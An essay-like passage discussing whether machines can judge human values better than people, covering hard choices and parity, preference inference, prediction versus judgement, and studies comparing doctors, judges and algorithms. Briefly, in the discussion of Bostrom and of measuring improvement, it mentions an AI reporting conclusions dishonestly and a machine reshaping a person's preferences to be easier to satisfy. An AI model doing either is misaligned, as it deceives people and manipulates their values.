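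A machine can make progress in working out what people want if it is given reasonable assumptions about how they go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overweight immediate rewards. It inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements around a simple grid. A few actions often fitted several sets of preferences, and in those cases the model captured the range of explanations that people gave. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a machine that wrongly assumes people are rational can do worse than one that ignores their behaviour. But a correct model of their irrationality lets it learn more, because the way people go wrong also depends on what they want. A machine that understood human error better than most people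 do could therefore be a better judge of what someone wants.

A machine may also mistake means for ends. If the trustees always put fundraising first, the machine might infer that they value money for its own sake, when they want it only to pay for lunches. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple constructed example, a machine using a standard method of learning from choices can produce a very bad outcome for the person it learned from, even if it confuses the two only slightly. This happens because the machine fully optimizes for the mixture of means and ends.

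Testing people can reveal more than watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the picks. If the user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, then an option that really succeeds with probability μ will seem to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). For example, if someone sees every success correctly but mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time will seem to work 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. They will then choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the option really worked 70% of the time. In simulations, programs that tried to tell the biased person from the unbiased one by their choices were right half the time, no better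 than chance.

Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which users discount failures more heavily the more confident they already are. If an observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The two kinds of simulated user became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds when the observer dictated the choice, and after 27 when users chose freely. The same test can fail for the simpler bias in the previous example, where misperception does not depend on belief. The researchers warn that so many failures in a row would drive real users away, and they oppose deceiving people with invented outcomes. Asking a tactful question is a gentler test that both machines and friends can use.

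### Choices with no determinate best answer

Suppose Maya can become a solicitor on £60,000 a year or play the clarinet in an orchestra. Joseph Raz made this pair of careers a standard example in philosophy. Maya knows a lot about both and has thought about what she wants, but neither career seems better to her. It is tempting to say that they are equally good, in which case she might as well toss a coin. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to show that this need not follow. Applied to Maya, it goes like this:

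1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a £1,000 pay rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, the pay rise would make law better than music. By step 3 it does not, so they are not equally good.

So law is neither better nor worse than music, and the two are not equally good. Chang argues that they can still be compared. Maya could easily compare law with a career as a clarinettist too bad to be hired. That clarinettist could improve in tiny steps up to Maya's own standard, and Chang finds it hard to believe that one tiny step could make the careers impossible to compare when they were comparable just before. She therefore proposes a fourth relation, being on a par, in addition to better, worse and equal.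 Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough of them does.

Vagueness may explain the whole case without a fourth relation. In a series of legal jobs that differ only in salary, from £20,000 to £300,000, music may be clearly better for Maya than the worst-paid job and clearly worse than the best-paid one. There may be a range in between where it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not. If salaries of £60,000 and £61,000 both fall within that range, a £1,000 rise will not make law definitely better. Steps 1 and 3 of the argument are then indeterminate rather than true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable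 Values* reports that supporters of this view also consider a new relation an unnecessary complication, since everyone already accepts that words are vague. John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples.

Chang replies that people may settle a vague question arbitrarily, for instance by stipulating that an odd vehicle counts as a bus. But nobody thinks a court may choose a child's foster home by stipulating a more precise meaning of "best interests" or by tossing a coin. This is a good point about how such choices feel, but it does not clearly refute the vagueness view. A court could refuse to toss a coin because it is unsure whether the case is borderline and a mistake would be so serious.

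The other reply is that one career is better, but Maya does not know which. *Hard Choices* answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You can taste both, so you are not missing information, yet you may still find that neither tastes better, even after someone adds cream to the pie. This is fairly convincing for desserts, but Maya cannot sample thirty years of each career, and Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something as well.

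These accounts have different consequences for machines. If Maya is merely ignorant, a machine that knew how thousands of similar people had fared in each career might find the better option when she could not. If the careers are on a par, or if "better" is vague here, there is no best option to find. A machine could still judge better than Maya by recognising this while she kept looking for a decisive consideration. In practice, a machine with more knowledge should be able to show that some seemingly hard choices are easy, but others may remain hard however much it knows.

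### Committing to an option

*Hard Choices* also argues that people can decide rationally when their options are on a par, by committing themselves to an option, or to something about it, and so giving themselves a new reason to choose it. If Maya commits herself to music, music may become the better career for her, although it was not better before. She can also drift, choosing law for its good points without committing herself to it. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies this idea to decisions about a child's medical treatment, where relieving suffering, supporting life and respecting the parents' rights may favour different options. On this view, it still makes sense for those involved to deliberate and then commit to caring more about some of these values than others.

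Chang wants to build this into AI systems. Most systems that compare two options can only rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Hers could also identify a hard choice and hand it to people. In her example, a factory's hiring software finds two leading candidates on a par: Arun, who is highly productive, and Bing, who is more creative and works better in a team. The software flags the choice, and the hiring committee discusses it and commits the firm to productivity. The software then gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, keeps its other rankings as they were, and applies the new weight to later candidates. If the committee chooses Arun without making that commitment, the software records the choice but still treats similar pairs as hard.

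The committee must actually commit itself. Chang argues that even a machine's perfect prediction could not replace the commitment, because the commitment itself creates the new reason. If the committee lied about its commitment, the software would rank later candidates by a priority that nobody held. Chang concedes that the approach would be slow, suited to only some fields, and very difficult to build. The possibility that two options are on a par also affects how researchers should interpret disagreement. Two courts may choose different foster homes for the same child because of noise, meaning variation that nothing relevant explains, or because the two homes were on a par.

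Goodman (2021) is more pessimistic. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, he concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices, and that people should not want it to. He argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is higher, so they cannot represent parity. If a machine scored Maya's careers, law and music would need the same score because neither is better. Law with the pay rise would then score higher than law without it, and therefore higher than music, which contradicts Maya's judgement.

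The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to machines that rank options by one score. A program could give each career two scores, one for income and one for fulfilment, and call a career better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. It would correctly rank law with the rise above law without it, and neither above music. The rule is too crude, since it also could not rank a fortune against a trivial gain in fulfilment, but it shows that computers can represent such cases. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, think that machines could learn to recognise parity only from new and very complex data about pairs of options, which is an engineering problem rather than an impossibility. Language models are also trained using a single number, but it measures how good their outputs are, not how good Maya's careers are. A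 model can therefore write that neither career is better and that £1,000 would not change this.

Goodman uses fairness as his main example. Researchers have proved that several attractive mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm generally cannot all hold at once. He infers that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The proof shows that designers must generally give up at least one definition, but one could still be better than the others for a particular purpose, such as hiring.

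Laitinen and Sahlgren agree with Goodman that machines cannot create reasons by committing themselves to something. If they are right, a machine cannot make music the better career for Maya, but neither could her sister, even if she understood Maya perfectly. The argument gives a special role to the person whose life it is and puts a machine in the same position as any human adviser. It does not show that people know more than machines about what is worth doing.

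### What it would mean to know better

If some things are worth doing regardless of what anyone thinks, knowing better means having more accurate beliefs about which things those are. Nick Bostrom's argument for deference in *Superintelligence* (2014) is easiest to understand on this view. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably have more accurate beliefs on most subjects, so people should defer to its opinion where they can. This is partly why he favoured giving such a machine a way to work out what to value instead of a fixed list of values, which would preserve its makers' mistakes. One version would tell the machine to do what is morally right and leave it to work out what that is.

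A machine that knows more than people do is a better guide to values only if it also understands values better. It could understand physics and psychology far better than anyone and still have learned a distorted idea of what matters. It might also report its conclusions dishonestly. Bostrom's argument is strongest for disputes that depend on facts. If the trustees disagree about leaflets because they disagree about how lonely people hear of lunch clubs, they should probably believe a better-informed machine.

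Suppose instead that what is worth doing for someone depends on what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. A machine could then know better than Maya if it predicted more accurately what she would want under those conditions. The artificial moral advisor that Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018 fits this view fairly well. Users would tell the software their moral principles, and it would gather the relevant facts, apply the principles consistently and recommend what to do. Giubilini and Savulescu adapted an idea from Roderick Firth, who analysed moral judgements in terms of how a fully informed, impartial, calm and consistent "ideal observer" would react. Their advisor would also be impartial, calm and consistent, but it would start from the user's own principles. It could also point out where those principles conflict with the user's verdicts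 on particular cases, so that the user could revise one or the other.

Such an advisor might help a trustee who believes in putting the loneliest people first but keeps voting for whatever draws the most people. It would do less for someone whose principles are bad. Chang gives the example of a narcissist whose preferences stay selfish even after he corrects his logic and factual beliefs. A machine that identified those preferences would have identified what is worthwhile for him to do according to the informed-preference view, but only what he wants according to an objective view.

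If people create some values by choosing, then before they choose there is no fact about which of two options on a par is better. A machine can still know what each option involves and whether the person has overlooked one that is plainly better than both. Some psychological evidence suggests that people form preferences as they choose. Goodman cites research in which people's preferences between the same things changed depending on whether researchers asked them to choose or to name a price. This fits the view that people create some values by choosing, but it also fits the view that people are inconsistent. In either case, a confident report of what someone "really" wanted all along may describe a preference that did not exist until the person was asked.

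The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes decisions of fact from decisions of judgement. In his blog essay *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), he says that anyone would prefer a machine that was demonstrably better at diagnosing cancer. But he thinks that questions such as immigration policy have no single right answer and depend on what a society values. Machines might apply the rules that people make and return hard cases to people.

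The division is useful for deciding who should have authority, but most real decisions contain both parts. An argument about immigration is partly about values and partly about wages and housing. Also, if a question of value has no right answer, people don't know the answer better than machines do, so the case for leaving it to people must rest on something else, such as their right to govern themselves. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security added that human verdicts can depend on whether the judge has had lunch. The same reader suggested that once a society has decided how to combine its members' values, there may be an objectively best policy that AI could help find. People would still have to decide whose values count and for how much.

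### Whether anyone could measure improvement

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, doubts that anyone could establish that a machine judges values better than people do. He accepts that human value judgements are fallible, so a machine would not have to be perfect to surpass them. But any test needs a standard, and asking people, whether ordinary users or supposedly wise ones, assumes that they judge well. Using a checklist of features that people associate with beauty also means assuming something about what beauty is. He contrasts this with chess, where the rules are fixed and it is clear who has won, so players can trust a program that beats them.

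His argument applies equally to people. If nobody can measure whether a machine judges better than a philosopher, nobody can measure whether the philosopher judges better than the machine, or than another philosopher. Prewitt goes too far in concluding that attempts to measure how good AI is at judging art and morality will never produce anything worth taking seriously. People who disagree about what matters most can still agree that a judge who missed the funder's letter made a mistake, or that one who gave opposite verdicts on identical cases got at least one of them wrong. Tests can find such errors without settling which values are correct, but they cannot rank two well-informed, consistent judges who care about different things.

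Prewitt also describes how scores could mislead. If people increasingly defer to AI systems, their opinions will move towards the systems' answers, and the rising agreement will make the machines appear to have improved when only the people have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more deliberate version, in which a machine meant to satisfy someone's preferences changes the person's behaviour to fit preferences that are easier to satisfy. A trustee's approval of a chatbot's advice is therefore weaker evidence if the chatbot helped form the values behind that approval. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording people's judgements before they see the machine's, but this will become harder as more people grow up consulting machines about what is worth doing.

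## How to tell missing information from different aims and from poor judgement

When two judges, human or machine, disagree about what is worth doing, one may know something the other does not, they may have different aims, or one may have reasoned badly. Only bad reasoning would make one of them the worse judge, and the verdicts alone rarely show which explanation is true.

### One disagreement, three possible causes

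Suppose the lunch club's funder lets the trustees spend the £6,000 as they like, and they ask a chatbot whether to spend it on the website or on leaflets and lifts. The website will bring in 20 new guests if the guests' adult children look for lunch clubs online, and none if they don't. Leaflets and lifts will bring in 8 either way. The chatbot estimates a 50% chance that the children search online, so it expects 10 new guests from the website and recommends it. The treasurer votes for leaflets and lifts.

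The treasurer may put the chance at 30% because they have spoken to three nearby clubs whose new websites brought in nobody. Or the treasurer may accept the 50% estimate but count each guest who comes by lift as one and a half, because they care most about housebound people. Or the treasurer may have the same facts and aims as the chatbot but lower the estimate to 30% because they dislike computers, even though the evidence supports 50%.

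| | Chance that the website works | Value of website | Value of leaflets and lifts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50% | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 8 | Website |
| Treasurer with more information | 30% | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 8 | Leaflets and lifts |
| Treasurer with different aims | 50% | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 8 × 1.5 = 12 | Leaflets and lifts |
| Treasurer with poorer judgement | 30% | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 8 | Leaflets and lifts |

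Asking the treasurer for an estimate would reveal a difference in aims, but it would not separate extra knowledge from bad reasoning, because both lead to 30%. Sharing the facts might separate them. If the chatbot lowers its estimate after hearing about the three clubs, the disagreement came from missing information. If the treasurer has no new facts to offer, someone could check whether the treasurer's forecasts about computers are usually too pessimistic. There may be several causes at once, and the chatbot may be the one that reasoned badly. If the options are on a par, the two could disagree without any of these causes.

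The trustees will see the results of only one option, which makes it hard to learn who decides better by waiting to see how decisions turn out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that when decisions are sequential, no test based on the decisions and their results can identify the better-informed of two agents. It also proves that a test can do so when decisions are simultaneous, but only by giving the decision-maker an incentive to decide badly. If people could also see what the rejected options would have achieved, they could pick the agent with the better results. The paper finds it more useful to have decision-makers publish forecasts of what their chosen actions will bring about.

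### Prediction and judgement

Separating forecasts from values is also the basis of a well-known economic model. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into prediction, which supplies the probability of each possible state of the world, and judgement, which is the work of finding out how good or bad each action would be in each state. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "judgement", which includes skill in weighing evidence. The decision-maker's problem is to find

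max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here x is an action and X is the set of available actions. The decision-maker does not know the state of the world, θ. The distribution F(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible states before any prediction, and F(θ | s) gives them after the prediction, or signal, s. The payoff from action x in state θ is u(x, θ). The integral multiplies each payoff by the probability of its state and adds the results, and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest total.

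For the lunch club, x is the choice between the website and the leaflets and lifts, θ is whether adult children search online, and s might be a survey of families. A treasurer who has heard about the three clubs has a different F(θ | s) from the chatbot, while a treasurer who cares most about housebound people has a different u. The formula has no term for bad reasoning, because it assumes the decision-maker calculates correctly.

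Textbook models usually take the payoffs, u, as known, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that someone has to discover them, which takes time and effort. One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs £95 and refusing a legitimate one costs £5 in lost business. The bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 5%, since 0.05 × £95 equals 0.95 × £5. If offended customers tend to leave, so that a wrong refusal also costs £95, the threshold rises to 50%. Two banks with the same fraud detector could therefore both be right if one refuses a payment with a 20% chance of fraud and the other approves it.

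They also work through a simple case with two states, in which a safe action always pays S and a risky action pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. Before using judgement, the decision-maker knows only that the risky action has probability v of paying R in any given state. The following table uses made-up values of R = 10, S = 6, r = 0 and v = ½. It assumes that the two states are equally likely, prediction is perfect and judgement is free.

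| What the decision-maker has | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | 6 |
| Prediction only | 6 |
| Judgement only | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

Prediction alone adds nothing here, because someone who knows the state but not what the risky action pays in it still faces a gamble worth only 5. Judgement alone helps when it shows that the risky action pays 10 in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. With both prediction and judgement, the decision-maker can take the risky action whenever it pays 10 in the actual state, which happens half the time. However, judgement usually takes time. If each period of thought has an even chance of success, and a payoff loses 10% of its value with each period of delay, the expected payoff with both falls from 8 to about 7.3.

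In this example, judgement adds 1 to the payoff without prediction and 2 with it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are generally complements, so judgement tends to become more valuable as the price of machine prediction falls. This benefits human judges only if machines cannot supply judgement too.

### Whether only people can discover payoffs

In an early draft of the model, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the three economists assigned judgement to people on the grounds that AI could not yet work out a human's utility function, apart from some rudimentary experiments. *The Value of Judgment*, a chapter of their book *Prediction Machines* (2018), makes the stronger claim that only humans provide judgement, because only they can express the relative rewards of different actions.

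They have since qualified this in places. The next chapter of the book, *Predicting Judgment*, describes how the driverless-car company Waymo had to teach its cars to brake smoothly for passengers' comfort. People cannot write down their judgement about thousands of such situations, so engineers train the cars instead. In the 2019 version of the model, people can encode judgement in machines once they know the best action in each state. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish payoff judgement, knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, noticing a chance to start or improve something. They write that generative AI provides aspects of both, although their equations still assign both to a human worker. In an interview published the same year, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Euchner and Agrawal (2025) return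 to the view that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

The claim could mean that payoffs belong to people, or that only people can find out what they are. The first is largely true by definition, since a payoff is how good or bad an outcome is for the person or body someone is deciding for. A surgeon can't decide how much a patient minds a scar, but can find out by asking. Researchers can test whether a machine can find out too.

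In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. The participants later made those new choices themselves. For the 267 people in the final sample, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of the new choices from the written instructions and 74% from the 13 earlier choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two earlier choices were as useful for prediction as the instructions.

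When an AI system wrote the instructions instead, the predictions were about as accurate as those based on past choices. The lottery preferences could therefore be put into words, but the participants found this difficult. They also did no better than chance at picking whether an agent using their instructions or one using their choices would represent them more accurately. These results count against the argument that machines can't supply judgement because only humans can express rewards. They don't show that machines infer payoffs better than people do, because no person made the same predictions from the same material. Lotteries are also much simpler than most decisions about what is worth doing.

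*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works out an investor's preferences through conversation. The system starts with 200 candidate sets of weights for how much the investor might care about things such as risk. Each set ranks the available portfolios. The system looks for the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking, then raises the probability of the sets that fit the answer. It can also use free text, so a remark such as "I love volatility" raises its estimate of the investor's risk tolerance.

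In tests, the system recommended better portfolios after the first few questions than language models did on their own. Tiwari and colleagues argue that a language model alone keeps no explicit record of its uncertainty about someone's preferences, and may give too much weight to irrelevant details of the conversation. However, they tested the system on simulated investors with definite preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody could check its conclusions about real investors as directly.

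A machine may also fill gaps in its instructions with its own preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures models' default preferences when they answer without reasoning first, and its estimates vary nearly fourfold between model families. Two equally skilled chatbots with the same documents could therefore disagree because their aims differ. Another risk is that the machine treats everyone as having roughly the same preferences. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) used more than 110,000 real choices by 1,000 Facebook users and found that choices became less distinctive when language models made them for people.

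So the claim that only people can discover payoffs no longer holds in general. Machines can infer a good deal about what someone wants from instructions, conversation and past choices, though they make many mistakes. But the economists' model assumes that people's aims are settled and worth pursuing.

### An expert who errs more but knows more

Records of predictions and outcomes offer another way to find out whether someone has private information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, introduce their method with an invented example:

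Y = X + U + ε

In the simulation, an expert and an algorithm both try to predict an outcome, Y. Both know X, only the expert knows U, and ε is random noise with a variance of 1. X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, and U anywhere between −1 and 1. The algorithm's prediction is X, which is the best it can do without U. The expert knows more but uses that information crudely, counting X and U each as +1 if positive and −1 if negative, and then adding some random error.

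The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from chance and 1/3 from not knowing U. The expert's is twice as large, at 2.67. Chance accounts for 1, the expert's own random error for another 1, and the expert's crude treatment of X and U for 1/3 each. Yet the expert has information that would improve the algorithm's predictions. If the expert supplied only whether U was positive or negative, the algorithm could add a half when it was positive and subtract a half when it was negative, and its error would fall to about 1.08. Someone who compared only the two totals might miss this and replace the expert with the algorithm.

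To detect such knowledge, Alur and colleagues test the null hypothesis that Y and the expert's prediction, written Ŷ, are independent given X:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

If this is true, someone who already knows X learns nothing more about the outcome from the expert's prediction. The test has four steps:

1. Find L pairs of cases in which X is identical or nearly identical.
2. Measure the expert's total error on these cases.
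3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Measure the total error again, and repeat the whole process K times.
4. Calculate the share of these shuffled datasets in which the expert's error is lower than in the real data, breaking ties at random. This share is roughly the p-value, the probability that the expert would do this well if the null hypothesis were true.

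Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the records, swapping the two decisions should improve the result about as often as it makes it worse. If swaps nearly always make it worse, the doctor is using information that is not in the records. In the invented example, with 1,000 cases, a test based on this idea detected the expert's private information 94% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers also matched cases on U, which left the expert with no private information, the test wrongly detected some only 3% of the time.

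### Doctors and patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They compared doctors' decisions to admit patients or send them home with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin level, into a number from 0 to 23. They counted admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse outcomes.

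| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Adverse cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

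The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but how much more depends on the aim. For every 1,000 patients, the doctors missed about 4 adverse cases and admitted about 440 people unnecessarily. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have missed about 113 adverse cases and caused about 93 unnecessary admissions. The doctors did better than that rule if missing an adverse case is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission. A lower threshold gives a fairer comparison because it is almost as cautious as the doctors. Admitting patients who scored above 1 would have caught nearly as many adverse cases as the doctors did and sent home more of the patients who didn't need admission.

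The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score left out. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed nothing, usually because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the 44 swaps that changed the results, 42 made them worse and 2 made them better. The p-value was below 0.001 with 500 pairs, 1,000 pairs and the maximum of 1,808, although 265 of the 1,808 were not exact matches. It was 0.003 with 250 pairs and 0.061 with 100, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

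The doctors may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, but the score ignores them. They may not appear in the patient's records either, but a doctor can ask about them. The doctors were thus arguably worse judges overall than a simple score, but still had knowledge that no algorithm could extract from the same nine facts.

The test also does well at ruling out the other two explanations. Greater skill in weighing the nine facts could not explain the result, because the patients in an exactly matched pair have the same nine facts. The result doesn't depend on how bad each kind of mistake is either. If the doctors admitted a patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent home one who did not, swapping the decisions would create one missed case and one unnecessary admission. Every swap that makes a difference either adds one mistake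 of each kind or removes one of each, so a doctor who dreads missing a case and a manager who worries about running out of beds would get the same p-value.

The test does not account for the possibility that the doctors' decisions affected the outcomes. If being in hospital makes an urgent procedure more likely, admitted patients will have more adverse outcomes on record than identical patients who went home, even if the doctors chose whom to admit at random. Alur and colleagues think this was a much smaller problem than it might have been, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because their data showed which discharged patients came back to the same hospitals. Bail decisions raise a similar problem, since nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

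The test shows that private information exists but not how useful it is, and the 44 informative pairs are a small part of the sample. It also does not show that a machine could never have the same information. A language model that read the doctor's notes, or asked the patient about blood thinners, might have all the information the doctor had. Testing this would be harder, because the method needs pairs of cases in which the machine has nearly the same information, and few patients have nearly identical notes. The same procedure could also reveal whether a machine's predictions reflected something that people missed, by matching cases on what the people knew and swapping the machine's predictions. Both versions of the test require an outcome that everyone accepts as the right one to predict.

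## Records of real decisions by doctors, judges and algorithms

For decades, psychologists and economists have used records of outcomes, such as students' college grades and defendants' missed court hearings, to compare people's predictions with those of a formula. Most of the formulas are far simpler than a language model, and the people often had information that the formula lacked.

### Clinicians and formulas

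The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In a clinical prediction, someone such as a psychologist thinks a case over and reaches a conclusion, while in a statistical prediction a clerk puts a few facts into a formula. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one was about relevance, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

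In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk used a formula based on their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Five experienced counsellors also predicted the grades. They had the same information, plus several more test scores, an eight-page form filled in by the student, another interviewer's notes and their own interview with the student. Among men, the correlation between predicted and actual grades (1 would be perfect and 0 useless) was 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the formula. Among women, it was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the formula. Neither difference was statistically significant. The counsellors had much more context than the clerk, but their predictions were not more accurate.

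Another study suggests that the difficulty lies in combining the features of a case rather than in seeing them. Skilled readers of interview records rated several specific features of each case reliably. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted clients' progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. The readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance, and the readers disagreed with one another.

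Meehl cautioned that this evidence had limits. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, return to crime, or recovery from severe mental illness. Little was known about how good the clinicians were. Some formulas also had an unfair advantage, because researchers had tested them on the same cases they had used to fit them.

He also described a situation in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but anyone who hears of one knows at once that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. The case resembles Dreyfus's quarrel between the jockey and the horse's owner, and it is the best argument for leaving a person in charge.

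Its practical importance depends on how often people who think they have found a broken leg are right. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies, neither had a clear lead. Meehl, in a 1996 preface to his book, put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, even though that is where one would expect them to learn about broken legs.

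A more recent dispute about extra information involved COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later paper, reports that these participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, which seemed to show that untrained people could match the software. The later paper repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms did better than people when the descriptions contained more risk factors, and the gap was especially large when participants did not get immediate feedback on their answers, which judges rarely get either.

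### Bail in New York

A judge who decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail is making a prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train and test an algorithm that estimated the risk that a defendant would not come back to court. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only this risk. The algorithm used facts that the judges also had, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear, so its main New York results on "crime" are about missed court dates.

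The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Perhaps the judges knew that these people were risky and thought jail was too harsh. To find out whether the judges had misjudged the risk, the researchers had to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. When a judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released, the researchers could not tell from the records whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

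Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases go to whichever judge is working. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved, so they can have the algorithm pick the ten it rates riskiest and count how many missed court dates jailing them would have prevented, without guessing what anyone in jail would have done. They can then compare that count with how many missed court dates the strict judge prevented by jailing ten more people.

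The following table compares stricter judges with the most lenient fifth.

| | Increase in share of defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual decisions | 13.0 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Jailing in order of predicted risk, for the same fall | 6.3 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Jailing in order of predicted risk, for the same increase | 13.0 percentage points | 32.9% |

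The stricter judges jailed extra people from every level of predicted risk, so they were not simply less willing to take risks. For instance, the second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if the algorithm made every decision. This meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by about 42% without increasing missed court dates. These figures are less secure than those in the table, because a judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that isn't in the records.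 The results were qualitatively similar even when the researchers assumed that unrecorded reasons mattered a great deal. They also found a similar pattern among 151,461 defendants charged with felonies in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009.

### Whether private information helped the judges

Judges see the defendant, hear the lawyers and notice who has come to court in support. If this unrecorded information improves their decisions, judges should do better than an algorithm that imitates them using only the records. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to do this by predicting the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It released people in order of how likely a judge was to release someone with the same recorded characteristics.

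The copy did much better than the real judges. Whatever made a judge depart from the usual decision, such as a bad mood or the defendant's appearance, did more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the judges were treating noise as information. Some of the judges' private information may still have been valuable, as the doctors' was in Alur's study of internal bleeding.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple decision trees, which use a short series of questions about a case, accurately modeled bail decisions from a few cues. This suggests that judges are less erratic than the picture above implies. But a judge who follows a crude rule most of the time can still depart from it for bad reasons. The rule may also give a cue the wrong weight, which would be a mistake even if the judge applied it consistently.

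### Mistakes that no aim would justify

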